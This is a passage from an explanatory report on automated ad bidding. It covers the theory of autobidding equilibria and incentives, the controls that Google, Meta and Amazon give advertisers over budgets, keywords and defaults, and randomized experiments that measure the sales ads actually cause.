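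Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Li and Tang proved that even an approximate one is PPAD-hard to compute. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. Huang, Liu and Yan settled the exact version in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (November 2026). They showed that computing an exact equilibrium in second-price auctions with return targets is as hard as computing one in a general three-player game, even if each advertiser wants at most four goods and no good has more than two bidders. They proved similar results for generalized second-price auctions, and for software that saves money by skipping some auctions instead of lowering its bids. Equilibria are much easier to compute in first-price auctions with uniform bids, which Li and Tang count among the advantages of that format.

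Choosing a good equilibrium is harder still. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) considers markets where finding some equilibrium is trivial, and proves that it is NP-hard (again, no fast method is known) to tell whether any equilibrium does even slightly better than the guaranteed half. A platform therefore can't count on a general method for steering bidders toward the best outcome. All these results concern the hardest cases that theorists could construct, so they don't show how hard these problems are in a typical advertising market.

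Platforms can run auctions without computing an equilibrium, because each bidder's software keeps adjusting its own multiplier. But if those adjustments always settled quickly, simulating them would be a fast way to find an equilibrium. The hardness results are therefore a reason to doubt that the adjustments always settle quickly.

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) gives examples where the multipliers don't always settle at an equilibrium. In a market with three advertisers, each can set the price that the next one pays. When the first raises its bids, the second pays more and cuts its own. The third then pays less and raises its bids, which makes the first pay more and cut back, and the same steps repeat in reverse. Such a market can cycle forever even though an equilibrium exists. A market with two advertisers may settle at either of two equilibria, depending on where the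 multipliers started.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that bids can also be chaotic. Chaotic bids, unlike cycling ones, are practically impossible to predict far ahead, because a tiny difference in the starting multipliers grows over time. They designed an elaborate market, with specially chosen goods and minimum prices, whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior. They also found chaos with only two bidders and two goods, but only when the software adjusts its multiplier in large steps.

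*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) presents a bidding algorithm for campaigns with a budget and a target. If every advertiser uses it, total value is guaranteed to be at least half of the best possible, whether or not the bids settle. The guarantee covers the advertisers as a group, so one shop's sales could swing widely from week to week while the total held up.

### When misstating a goal pays

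A profit-seeking shop that breaks even at $45 a sale would earn the most in the three-block example by entering $26.67, so it already has one reason to enter something other than its true limit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) showed that even an advertiser who wants as many sales as possible can sometimes do better by misstating its limit.

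In their example, two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions. Batches of searches work the same way:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shoe shop | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to its rival | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

The shop has a budget of $20 and the rival has $49. Neither has a target, and we assume neither bids above its values. In one stable outcome, the shop bids 70% of its values and the rival bids 91%. The shop wins the first two batches, worth $42.10 to it, for $19.11. The rival wins the other two for $35 and can't afford a third.

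Now the shop tells its software that it has only $10. The first outcome is no longer possible, because the shop can't pay for two batches at those prices. If it cut its bids far enough to make that outcome affordable, the rival could buy more with its $49 and would raise its bids. In the only stable outcome left, the shop bids its full values and the rival bids about 22% of its values. The shop wins the first three batches, worth $72.10, for $10. The rival keeps the fourth for $20 and can't add the third, because the two together would cost $50.

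The lower budget helps by ruling out the bad outcome. The good outcome was also possible with the true budget of $20, so a cautious shop would see a reason to lie but an optimistic one would not. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) points out that, in general, when a market has several equilibria, it isn't obvious what it means for honesty to be the best policy.

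Targets can have the same effect. Li and Tang constructed a second-price market in which an advertiser gains value by lowering its target cost. Its lower bids set off a chain of adjustments among three competitors, and one of them eventually gives up part of a good that the advertiser wants. An advertiser would need to know a lot about its rivals to plan this. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that the incentive weakens when advertisers value the same searches highly, which makes competition strong everywhere.

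Changing the auction format can remove an advertiser's incentive to misstate its budget or target. Alimohammadi and colleagues showed that first-price auctions with uniform bidding do this. But uniform bidding isn't the best strategy in those auctions, so an advertiser might still gain in other ways, such as by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

In *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which single-item auctions make it safe for profit-seeking bidders to report both their value and their required return. Their analysis depends mostly on the value divided by the required return, which is the most a bidder can pay. For example, a bidder who values the item at $80 and requires $2 of value per dollar spent can pay at most $40. If the auction awards the item without a lottery, who wins and what they pay depend almost entirely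 on these caps. The result doesn't carry over directly to a campaign whose target is an average across thousands of auctions.

### Whose values, and whose agent?

Nearly all of this theory assumes the predicted values are correct. The chaos paper, for instance, gives each bidder's software a perfect model of what every item is worth. The feedback loop can compensate for some errors. If the software overestimates every shopper's chance of buying by a quarter, sales come in below the forecast, the average cost rises, and the loop lowers the multiplier. But the loop can't correct errors that differ between groups of shoppers. If the software overestimates the chance of buying for people on phones and underestimates it for people on laptops, it can hit a $40 average while buying too many phone impressions, because a single multiplier raises or lowers both kinds of bid together.

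Even an accurate prediction can mislead the bidding, because the formula normally uses the chance of a sale that the platform will credit to the ad, rather than the chance of a sale that the ad will cause. Someone with boots already in the shopping basket therefore attracts a high bid, even though they may buy the boots without seeing the ad.

The other assumption is that the bidding software works for the buyer. Li and Tang point out that the platform typically supplies the bidding software, the predictions and the auction rules, and regulators and courts have examined what sellers did with that position. The seller has a conflict of interest even if the software follows its instructions exactly. In the three-block example, the seller earns $6,000 from a $40 target and would earn $4,000 from a bidder that maximized the shop's profit. The seller could also raise its minimum price for the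 first 100 sales from $20 to $30. The software would still buy all 175 sales, at an average of exactly $40. The shop would pay $1,000 more, and its account would still show the campaign as on target.

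## Product documents: what advertisers can set, see and refuse

Some settings in these products are limits that the software stays within, and others are averages or hints. In the theory, budgets and targets are always limits. The platforms explain the difference in help pages and sales presentations, which they revise as the controls change.

A setting is binding if the software must stay within it, advisory if the software uses it as a target or an input but doesn't have to follow it, and overridable if the software may go past it under stated conditions.

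### Who decides what

The table below compares five ways to buy ads. In a manual search campaign on Google, a person enters keywords and a maximum bid for each. An automated search campaign has a target cost or return and uses AI Max, a set of features from 2025 that looks for searches beyond the advertiser's keywords. Google's end-to-end campaign is Performance Max, and Meta's is Advantage+. Amazon's is Full-Funnel Campaigns, which combines ads in Amazon's shopping results with display, video and streaming television. The advertiser supplies the products, the creative material and a budget, and Amazon's AI decides the rest (Shields, 2026, *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*).

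| | Manual search | Automated search | Performance Max | Meta Advantage+ | Amazon Full-Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known only to the advertiser; the software gets bids | Choice of conversions: binding | Choice of conversions: binding | Choice of objective and conversion: binding | Amazon optimizes for outcomes such as new customers and long-term sales |
| Budget | Monthly limit: binding. Daily figure: overridable | Same | Same | Weekly limit: binding. Daily figure: overridable | Advertiser sets the amount; Amazon divides it among formats |
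| Bid | Maximum per click: binding | Target cost or return: advisory | Target cost or return: advisory | Cost goal: advisory. Optional bid cap: binding | No control |
| Keywords | Overridable: ads also match searches with a similar meaning | Advisory: the software adds searches | "Search themes": advisory | Not used | No control |
| Audience | Location: binding. Customer lists: binding if the advertiser chooses | Same | Location: binding. "Audience signals": advisory | Location and minimum age: binding. Age range, gender and interests: advisory | No control |
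| Placement | Google search; partner sites optional: binding | Same | Software chooses among Google's services | Software chooses; restricting it ends Advantage+ status | No control |
| Reporting | Searches and their cost, without rare searches | Same, plus the searches AI Max added | Results by channel and search | Results by placement and age group; no individual bids | Cost and sales; sources differ on results by format |
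| Exclusions | Negative keywords: binding | Negative keywords, brands, web pages: binding | Negative keywords, brands, sites: binding | Customer lists: binding | None listed |

The Amazon column comes mostly from sources outside Amazon. *What Does Amazon's Full-Funnel Campaigns Beta Mean for My Pet Brand?*, by the advertising agency Netpeak, describes a test version that takes exactly three products, requires at least $200 a day, and doesn't break down results by format. *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader* (Brinsa, 2026), written after the September 2026 launch, reports that Amazon does break down results by format but doesn't let advertisers select channels or audiences. The two accounts of the results may differ because they describe different versions.

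Help pages and presentations can't show how many advertisers use a control, and a control that few advertisers use restrains very little spending. These documents also can't show that a control works as described. The shoe shop could check a negative keyword (a word that stops its ad from appearing) by looking for that word in its search report, but it has no similar way to check whether Meta's software gave any weight to a suggested age range.

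Advertisers who set bids manually also have less information to use. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* lists the facts that a person can use to adjust a bid: time of day, device, location and whether the searcher is on a customer list. Automated bidding also uses others, such as the browser, operating system and language. Google's example is a mortgage lender that sees 20% fewer conversions per click on phones and cuts its phone bids by 20%. The cut also applies in the mornings, when people research loans on their phones before work and the lender's phone ads do well. This is a reasonable argument for automated bidding, but it doesn't explain why an advertiser should have to give up other controls, such as the choice of searches.

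### Is the budget a hard limit?

Google's budget is a hard limit on what the advertiser pays over a month, but not over a day. On 4 October 2017, Google raised the most it could bill on any one day from 20% over the daily budget to 100% over, as Optmyzr's *AdWords can now spend twice your daily budget* describes. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers cannot opt out or use the daily budget to set a strict daily cap. Campaigns that pay per conversion have only the monthly limit.

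In 2026, Google made the monthly spending limit a target for campaigns that run only on certain days. Suppose the shoe shop enters its usual $329 a day but advertises only on weekdays. In a month with 22 weekdays, the software used to aim to spend 22 × $329, or about $7,200. It now aims to spend the full monthly limit of 30.4 × $329, or about $10,000. To keep spending $7,200, the shop would have to lower its daily budget to about $238.

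The effect is larger for shorter schedules. PPC Land's *Google Ads budget pacing with ad scheduling* gives the example of a campaign with a $100 daily budget that runs from Monday to Thursday and used to spend about $1,700 a month. Under the new rule, Google would aim to spend $3,040. Google's email to advertisers, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026), gave a start date of 1 March, but Google's help page gives 1 June. On that page, Google tells advertisers that they don't need to act, though they should adjust their budgets if the change affects their spending goals. An advertiser who misses the notice could therefore spend far more without changing a setting.

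An advertiser can still limit its spending by lowering the daily budget. After a mid-month change, the new monthly limit is the amount already spent plus the new daily budget times the days remaining. If the shop has spent $6,000 and cuts its daily budget to $100 with 15 days left, it can't pay more than $7,500 for the month.

Two other features give the software more freedom over timing:

- A campaign total budget sets one amount for a period of 3 to 90 days and removes the daily limits. Google, in a 2026 presentation for advertisers, reports that people who used it made 66% fewer manual adjustments. That is a measure of work saved, not of sales gained.
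- Demand-led pacing spends more on busy days and less on slow ones. Google's *Demand-led budget pacing* promises that the daily and monthly limits still hold.

The presentation also promotes "demand-led budgets". A campaign has one if it uses less than 90% of its daily budget. Google therefore encourages advertisers to set budgets that their campaigns don't reach, so that they don't run out of money when demand rises. The target is then the only limit on spending, and it is advisory. For advertisers who have money left over and want more sales, the presentation suggests checking whether the target is too restrictive and the targeting too narrow.

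Meta's daily budget is also an average. According to its help pages, Meta can spend up to 75% more than the daily budget on a given day (the limit was 25% until 2025), but no more than seven times the daily budget in a calendar week.

A campaign can stay within its budget and still waste the money. The Verge reported in May 2024 that some advertisers' Advantage+ shopping campaigns on Meta had been spending far too fast since early that year. One agency owner checked two clients' campaigns on a February morning and found that about three quarters of the day's budget had been spent in a couple of hours. The price per impression was roughly ten times the normal level, and the ads had brought in almost no sales. Meta replied that it had fixed some technical issues and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers.

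These reports come from individual advertisers, so they don't measure how common the problem was. But they show that a daily budget guarantees little, since a campaign can spend all of it by early morning without breaking any rule. A bid cap might have helped, though a capped campaign could also have overpaid if the fault lay in Meta's predictions.

### How keywords became suggestions

A keyword used to be close to an order. If the shoe shop entered "leather boots" as an exact-match keyword, its ad appeared only when someone typed those words. Google loosened this in steps:

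- **2012:** Exact match began to include misspellings and plurals, unless the advertiser opted out.
- **2014:** Google removed the opt-out.
- **2017:** Exact match began to ignore word order and words such as "in" and "for".
- **2018:** It began to include searches with the same meaning. The keyword "yosemite camping" could now match "campsites in yosemite".
- **2019:** Google extended same-meaning matches to phrase match, a looser setting in which the search has to contain the keyword's phrase.
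- **2021:** Google retired a setting that let advertisers mark the words a search had to include.
- **2024:** Broad match, the loosest setting, became the default for new search campaigns.
- **2025:** AI Max began to match ads to searches by reading the advertiser's website and ads, with no keyword needed.

These changes later came up in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Because of them, an advertiser that names one search now gets others with it, and can only exclude the ones it doesn't want.

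The software widens the keywords an advertiser chooses but applies exclusions much more literally. If the shoe shop excludes "boot repair", Google can still show its ad to someone who searches for "boot repairs", because a negative keyword doesn't cover plurals. The shop has to list each form it wants to exclude.

According to Google's presentation, AI Max is now the default for new campaigns. Google will retire Dynamic Search Ads, an older tool that matches searches to an advertiser's web pages, in February 2027. It offers a one-click upgrade to AI Max. Advertisers can still exclude words, brands and web pages. AI Brief, a feature in closed testing, lets them describe in their own words which searches and people they want.

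According to the presentation, advertisers who adopt AI Max or Performance Max get an average of 15% more conversions or conversion value on search at a similar cost or return. A footnote limits this average to advertisers outside retail who already get at least 30% of their search conversions or value from these products. Advertisers who tried AI Max and got little from it would be left out, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a new user should expect.

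### Paying more to find new searches

With Smart Bidding Exploration, an advertiser accepts a lower return to reach more kinds of customers. The feature works with target-return bidding. The advertiser has to switch it on and choose a tolerance between 5% and 30%, and the software lowers the target by that proportion. In the example from Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, a 10% tolerance lowers a target return of 200% to 180%.

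Exploration raises bids for particular groups of searches that the campaign has rarely won, whereas lowering the target without this feature raises them more or less evenly across all searches, like the single multiplier in the theory. With exploration, a mortgage lender that already does well on "home loan", for example, might reach borrowers who phrase their search in less obvious ways.

The feature conflicts with most of the other limits an advertiser might set. Google switches exploration off if the budget becomes a constraint. It also advises advertisers not to set a maximum price per click or raise the target beforehand to cancel out the tolerance. It recommends a trial of at least six weeks, judged mainly by "traffic diversity", which measures how varied the searches are and can rise while profit falls.

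Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Ads Smart Bidding Exploration* reports Google's claim that campaigns using the feature get 19% more conversions on average. Suppose the shoe shop's average order is $100, of which $45 is left before advertising costs. Its $40 cost per sale is a target return of 250%. With a 10% tolerance, the target falls to 225%, or $44.44 per sale. If the shop gets the average gain and the software uses the whole tolerance, the result is:

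| | Sales | Ad cost | Cost per sale | Profit after ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $4,000 | $40.00 | $500 |
| With exploration | 119 | $5,289 | $44.44 | $66 |

The 19 extra sales cost about $68 each, so the shop loses $23 on every one. With a tolerance of 30%, the average cost per sale could rise to $57, which is more than a sale is worth. Exploration could still be profitable if the new customers buy again, or if the software finds cheap searches and doesn't need the whole tolerance. But the shop would have to work this out from its own margins, which neither the target nor the diversity score includes.

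In June 2026, Google extended exploration to shopping campaigns and to Performance Max campaigns that don't use a product list, according to MediaPost's *Google Ads, Platforms See Major Bidding Changes*. Google also began testing a "promotion mode" that temporarily changes bidding during a sale. That same month, it shortened the names of its target-based strategies without changing how they bid, according to its *About Target ROAS bidding*.

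Amazon has described a similar trade-off. Ruether's *Amazon unBoxed 2026*, written for the agency Tinuiti, reports that in tests of a tool that adjusts targeting, bids and budgets automatically, advertisers saw 13% more sales and a 7% lower return on ad spending. If the 13% refers to sales revenue, spending rose by about 21%. An advertiser that had earned $4.00 in sales per ad dollar would have earned about $2.40 in sales on each extra dollar.

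### Defaults and the cost of refusing

*Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's guide to its tool for buying display, video and audio ads offers three ways to build a campaign. The automated one, DVA+, is selected by default, so advertisers have to change the setting to get the more manual controls of the other two. In the guide, Amazon advises against budget caps because they can keep a campaign from spending its full budget. It also warns that changing the performance measure after launch resets what the system has learned, so an advertiser that chose the wrong measure has to pay for another learning period to correct it.

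PPC Land reports in *Amazon calls its ad platform an agent* (Rijo, 2026) that the manual controls are available to only some US advertisers.

Defaults can also change what an existing campaign buys. Since 10 August 2026, Amazon's Sponsored Products ads, which normally appear in its shopping results, have also been eligible to appear in product reviews and buying guides on other sites. KampaignLab's *Amazon Sponsored Products Move Into Creator Content* (2026) explains that Amazon enrolled campaigns automatically, at their existing bids and budgets. Unless sellers opted out, the bids they had set for shoppers on Amazon also applied to readers on those sites.

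Advertisers who refuse automation can lose access to some ad space. The conversational ads that Google is testing in its AI search results are available only through AI Max and Performance Max, according to its presentation. An advertiser who insists on choosing every keyword can still do so, but can't buy those ads.

Large advertisers are better placed to refuse. Ruether writes that Tinuiti doesn't yet recommend broad adoption of Full-Funnel Campaigns for most of its clients, because many have deliberate audience and budget requirements that the product may not accommodate. Netpeak likewise advises brands that already have a specialist team to skip it. A small shop that has never bought video ads may not lose any control it was using if it adopts the product.

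### Controls that advertisers got back

Performance Max had very few controls at its launch in November 2021. An advertiser couldn't add negative keywords to a campaign itself, see a full list of the searches it had paid for, or find out how much of its money went to YouTube and how much to search. Advertisers and agencies complained about this for years, and Google added much of what they had asked for:

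| Date | What Google added to Performance Max |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Negative keywords for a whole account, and brand exclusions |
| January 2025 | Negative keywords for a single campaign, up to 100 |
| March 2025 | A higher limit of 10,000 negative keywords per campaign |
| From April 2025 | Results by channel, and a full report of search terms |

Brand exclusions matter because someone who types the shoe shop's name into Google is probably about to visit the shop anyway. Conversions from those searches are cheap, so they bring down the average cost and let the system buy expensive conversions elsewhere while still meeting its target. Excluding the shop's name leaves less room for those expensive conversions. For more than a year after launch, advertisers had no standard way to exclude their own names.

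The channel report showed advertisers the spending and results for each channel but didn't let them set each channel's share of the budget. If the shoe shop learns that 40% of its budget goes to video and produces few sales, it can't tell Performance Max to spend only 20% there. It can change its ads or its target and see whether the split changes, or it can leave Performance Max and run separate campaigns.

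Platforms have also taken controls and data away from advertisers. In September 2020, Google, citing privacy, began leaving searches made by few people out of its search reports, so advertisers could no longer see some of what they were paying for. A year later it restored some of the missing data. In 2024, Meta stopped letting advertisers exclude people by interest in new campaigns, and in 2025 it stopped delivering older campaigns that still did so. An agency whose procedures depend on a particular exclusion can't count on having it the following year.

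## Randomized experiments: reported sales against sales the ads caused

An advertiser that no longer chooses the searches, the audience or the placement can still see the results in its account. Those results count the sales attributed to the ads, and only an experiment can show how many of those sales the ads caused.

Suppose a retailer spends $40,000 in a month on ads on a social network. The network takes two million people who fit the campaign and randomly splits them into two equal groups, only one of which can see the ads. That group makes 10,000 purchases, and the other, called the holdout group, makes 9,000. Since the groups differ only in whether they can see the ads, the ads caused about 1,000 sales, at a cost of $40 each. However, the network credits 4,000 sales to the ads, so the retailer's account shows a cost of $10 per sale.

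Nobody has to cheat to produce this gap. It comes from the way the software picks people. Suppose it showed the ads to 200,000 people in the eligible half, and would have picked a similar 200,000 in the holdout group:

| | Purchases in the eligible half | Purchases in the holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people the software picks | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 800,000 other people | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 |

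In the holdout group, which saw no ads, the people the software would have picked were more than three times as likely to buy as everyone else. The software was finding likely buyers, as the retailer had asked. An analyst with no holdout group would see only the first column, in which 2.5% of the people who saw the ads bought something, compared with about 0.6% of the rest. Attributing the whole difference to the ads would credit them with 3,750 sales.

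Researchers usually report an ad's effect as lift, the extra sales divided by the sales that would have happened anyway. Here the lift is 1,000 ÷ 9,000, or 11%.

### Ways to withhold an ad

Burtch and colleagues describe how Meta assigns people to the groups in its holdout tests. The system combines each user's ID with a random number specific to the test, scrambles the result with a fixed formula and uses the output to assign the user to a group. Every test gets a new random number, so being in one advertiser's holdout group doesn't affect a user's chance of being in another's.

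Meta then counts purchases by everyone in both groups, including the 800,000 people in the example's eligible half who never saw the ads. Comparing only the people who saw the ads with the whole holdout group would bring back the original problem, because the software chose who saw them.

Ghost ads, which Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer described in 2017, solve this. Whenever the ad would have appeared to someone in the holdout group, the system records a "ghost" impression and shows the next ad in line. The analyst can then compare people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it, which is the top row of the table. The estimate is still 1,000 sales, but the margin of error falls from about ±280 sales for the whole groups to about ±190 for the top row. This margin is roughly twice the square root of the sum of the two counts being compared. Meta also shows the holdout group the next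 ad in line, but it doesn't limit the comparison to people who saw or would have seen the ad.

Before ghost ads, advertisers often showed the holdout group an ad for a charity. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why that fails on a platform that targets ads. The algorithm also shows the charity's ad to people likely to respond to it. In a test they ran in Detroit, women made up 57.0% of the people who saw an ad for a school attendance program but 50.8% of those who saw one for a youth sports league. Neither audience would match the audience for the advertiser's own ad.

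A regional test withholds ads from places instead of people:

1. The advertiser divides the country into regions, such as television markets, and collects past sales for each.
2. It finds regions whose sales have moved together and picks at random which ones will lose the ads.
3. It switches the ads off there for several weeks and keeps them running elsewhere.
4. It uses sales in the other regions to predict what the regions without ads would have sold, and compares that with what they did sell.

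Suppose the regions that lose the ads normally sell half as many shoes as the regions that keep them. During the test, the regions with ads sell 4,200 pairs, so the others would have sold 2,100 if they had kept the ads. They sell 2,000, so the missing ads would have caused 100 sales. If those ads would have cost $8,000, that is $80 per sale.

A regional test doesn't require tracking anyone, and the advertiser can run it without relying on the platform's figures. It also includes sales in physical shops. But a country has only a few hundred regions at most, so a heat wave or a rival's promotion in a few of them can easily hide the effect of the ads.

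The industry accepts in principle that randomized trials are the way to measure the sales that ads cause. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025), a paper about Amazon's measurement system, calls them the recognized solution and notes that the IAB and the Media Rating Council recommended them in their 2024 guidelines for retail media.

### Search ads at eBay

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on search ads, conducted at eBay. The company already allocated this spending by machine, using software that set bids on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations.

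In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its own name, and kept buying them on Google as a comparison. It got 99.5% of the lost clicks back through the unpaid links on the same pages. People who typed "ebay shoes" were already looking for eBay, so the company had been paying for visits it would mostly have received anyway.

eBay then stopped bidding on all other keywords for 60 days in randomly chosen regions with about 30% of its US traffic. Sales barely changed. A conventional statistical analysis of eBay's spending had put the return above 1,600%, but the experiment put it at −63%, meaning eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar. New and infrequent customers bought more because of the ads, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers who would have bought without the ads.

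eBay was already famous, which is a good reason not to apply the −63% to other companies. A person who searches for "leather boots" might go to eBay without any ad, but won't go to a shop they have never heard of, and a small shop's unpaid link may be on the tenth page. eBay's own results support this caution, since the ads worked on people who didn't know the site well. The finding about brand names applies better to other companies, because someone who types a small shop's name has already heard of it. However, the shop may have more reason than eBay to fear that a rival will buy the space above its link.

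### Can statistics replace the holdout group?

Most campaigns run without a holdout group, so analysts try to correct for the software's choices afterward. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018; journal version 2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues tested such corrections on 15 Facebook campaigns that had holdout groups. They first estimated each campaign's effect without the holdout group, by comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who didn't. Then they checked the estimates against the experiments.

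The experiments had between 2 million and 150 million users each and 1.5 billion ad impressions in all, according to a presentation of the work by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016). Even with this much data, the methods generally overestimated the effect of the ads. Gordon and colleagues found that in half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used.

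*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 experiments that ran between November 2019 and March 2020, with a median of 7.3 million users each. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including the prediction Facebook uses in its auction of how likely the person was to convert. They tried matching, an established technique that compares people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. They also tried double machine learning, a newer technique that predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then looks for a relationship between the ad exposure and the purchases that those predictions leave unexplained.

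| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If a group would have made 10,000 purchases without ads, a true lift of 5% means 500 extra sales, while an estimated lift of 24% means 2,400, almost five times as many. In the revised figures from the 2023 journal version of *Close Enough?*, the typical estimate for the final steps toward a purchase was still off by 62 percentage points, when the median true lift was 6%.

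*Close Enough?* attributes the errors more to the data than to the models. To correct for the software's choices, an analyst would need to know, for every auction, whether the ad was entered, whether it won and whether it was then shown. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day and doesn't keep those records for measurement. An outside firm has even less data, so it is unlikely to do better. The methods came closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, possibly because the latter group includes more people who were about to buy.

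One of the three researchers worked at Meta, and the result benefits Meta by making its own testing tool hard to replace. But the finding also casts doubt on the attributed sales that Meta's advertisers normally see, which don't correct for the software's choices. The advertisers in the study had chosen to run experiments, so the typical lift for other advertisers could be higher or lower.

### Why small advertisers rarely get an answer

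Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments by large US retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total and most reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer could finish such a test without knowing whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

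The sales that ads cause are hard to measure because purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an ad costs very little per person and needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of customers' spending was commonly ten times the average. For example, a retailer's customers might spend an average of $7 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $70. If the ads cost 14 cents a person and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the ads break even when they raise average spending by 28 cents.

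With one million people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in average spending is

2 × $70 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 20 cents

Half of that, 10 cents, is profit. Dividing that by the 14-cent cost gives an uncertainty in the return on investment of about 70 percentage points in each direction. To reduce the uncertainty to 10 points, the retailer would need a test 50 times as large, with 100 million people.

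Counting purchases instead of dollars removes some of the noise, but small advertisers still have too little data for a precise estimate. In the example with two million people, the ads caused 1,000 sales, give or take 280, so the true cost per sale is probably between $31 and $55. A business one tenth the size might spend $4,000 and see 1,000 purchases with the ads and 900 without. The estimate is again $40 per sale, but the plausible range runs from $21 to more than $300. The shoe shop, which has $45 left from each sale before advertising, would profit at $21 and lose money at $300. At one hundredth of the size, with 100 purchases against 90, the result is consistent with the ads having no effect.

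The shop could run the test longer, but halving the margin of error would take four times as many sales, and by then the season, the ads and probably the algorithm would have changed. The shop would also have to keep its ads from a large share of its potential customers during the test. *Close Enough?* mentions pressure inside companies to skip the control group so that a campaign reaches as many people as possible.

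Regional tests need even more spending. In *Most Agency Incrementality Tests Are Decorative*, the marketing agency Elevarus puts the minimum at about $40,000 a month per channel for a four-week test. This is a rule of thumb without published data behind it, but the shoe shop spends so much less that the exact figure hardly matters. The agency suggests that smaller advertisers use Meta's or Google's own holdout tests, which means relying on the company that sold the ads to measure their effect.

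### What tests since 2025 add

Those experiments predate Performance Max and Advantage+, and the algorithms and people's shopping habits have changed since. Much of the newer evidence comes from companies that sell ad measurement. *The Meta Report* (2025) covers 640 incrementality tests that one of these companies, Haus, ran for brands advertising on Meta. On average, the ads raised the brand's main measure of success, such as sales, by about 19%.

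This effect is much larger than the 5% or 6% in *Close Enough?*, but the two aren't comparable. Haus gives an average, which a few very successful campaigns can pull up, while *Close Enough?* gives a median. The advertisers also differ. According to Haus's *Is Meta Incremental?* (2025), the average brand in the sample spends $14 million a year on Meta, more than 100 times the shoe shop's whole advertising budget. These brands also chose to pay for testing, and Haus has an interest in results that make testing look worthwhile.

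Haus points out that lift alone doesn't show whether ads are worth buying. If the shoe shop would sell 1,000 pairs a month without ads, a 19% lift is 190 more pairs. If the ads cost $10,000, the shop spends about $53 on advertising for each extra pair and loses money.

The Haus tests also compared Advantage+ with campaigns that advertisers set up by hand, which did better 58% of the time, according to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage, But It's Complicated*. Haus called the result close and noted that the data didn't reflect recent improvements to Meta's ad recommendation model, so the result is weak evidence about the campaigns Meta sells now.

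Another measurement firm, Stella, published results from 225 regional tests run from August 2024 to December 2025 for brands that sell directly to consumers. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's site, reports a median of $2.31 in extra sales per advertising dollar. The median for ads on searches for the brand's own name was $0.70, the lowest of any channel. The eBay result for ads on brand-name searches thus seems to hold a decade later for far less famous companies.

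Digital Applied treats $1.00 in sales per dollar of advertising as the break-even point, which ignores the cost of the goods. The shoe shop keeps $45 from a $100 order, so it needs $2.22 in extra sales to cover a dollar of advertising. At Stella's overall median, it would make a profit of about 4 cents per dollar of advertising.

Some figures from these firms partly reflect which customers stayed. Haus' *The TikTok Report* says that brands that ran three or more tests on TikTok raised their spending there by an average of 13%, relative to search and other social media. Brands with a disappointing first test had less reason to run more, so the figure can't show how well TikTok ads work for a typical brand.

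Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 of Meta's holdout tests from the spring of 2025, covering about 15.5 billion user observations. They compared the groups on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a person for ad targeting. Only 0.16% of the differences were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Most of the team works for Meta, and an outsider couldn't repeat the check because advertisers can see only age and gender in their test results. The findings are still strong evidence that Meta splits people at random and so compares similar groups, though they don't show that the sales data used in the tests are accurate.

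### Sales that attribution misses

Attribution can also make ads look worse than they are. A person might see the shoe shop's ad on Instagram and then buy the boots on Amazon or in a department store, where the shop's code can't record the sale. In the Haus tests, brands that also sold through other retailers got 32% of the ads' effect outside their own sites. If the ads cause 100 sales and 32 happen elsewhere, a count of sales on the shop's site can include at most 68 of them. It may well include another 150 that the ads didn't cause. These errors work in opposite directions, and an advertiser who sees only the total can't tell which is larger.

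An experiment handles both errors if it counts all sales. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a holdout group buys less of the product in total, so it does not matter which shop records the sales. A platform's own test may not count all sales, because it uses the sales that the advertiser reports to the platform.

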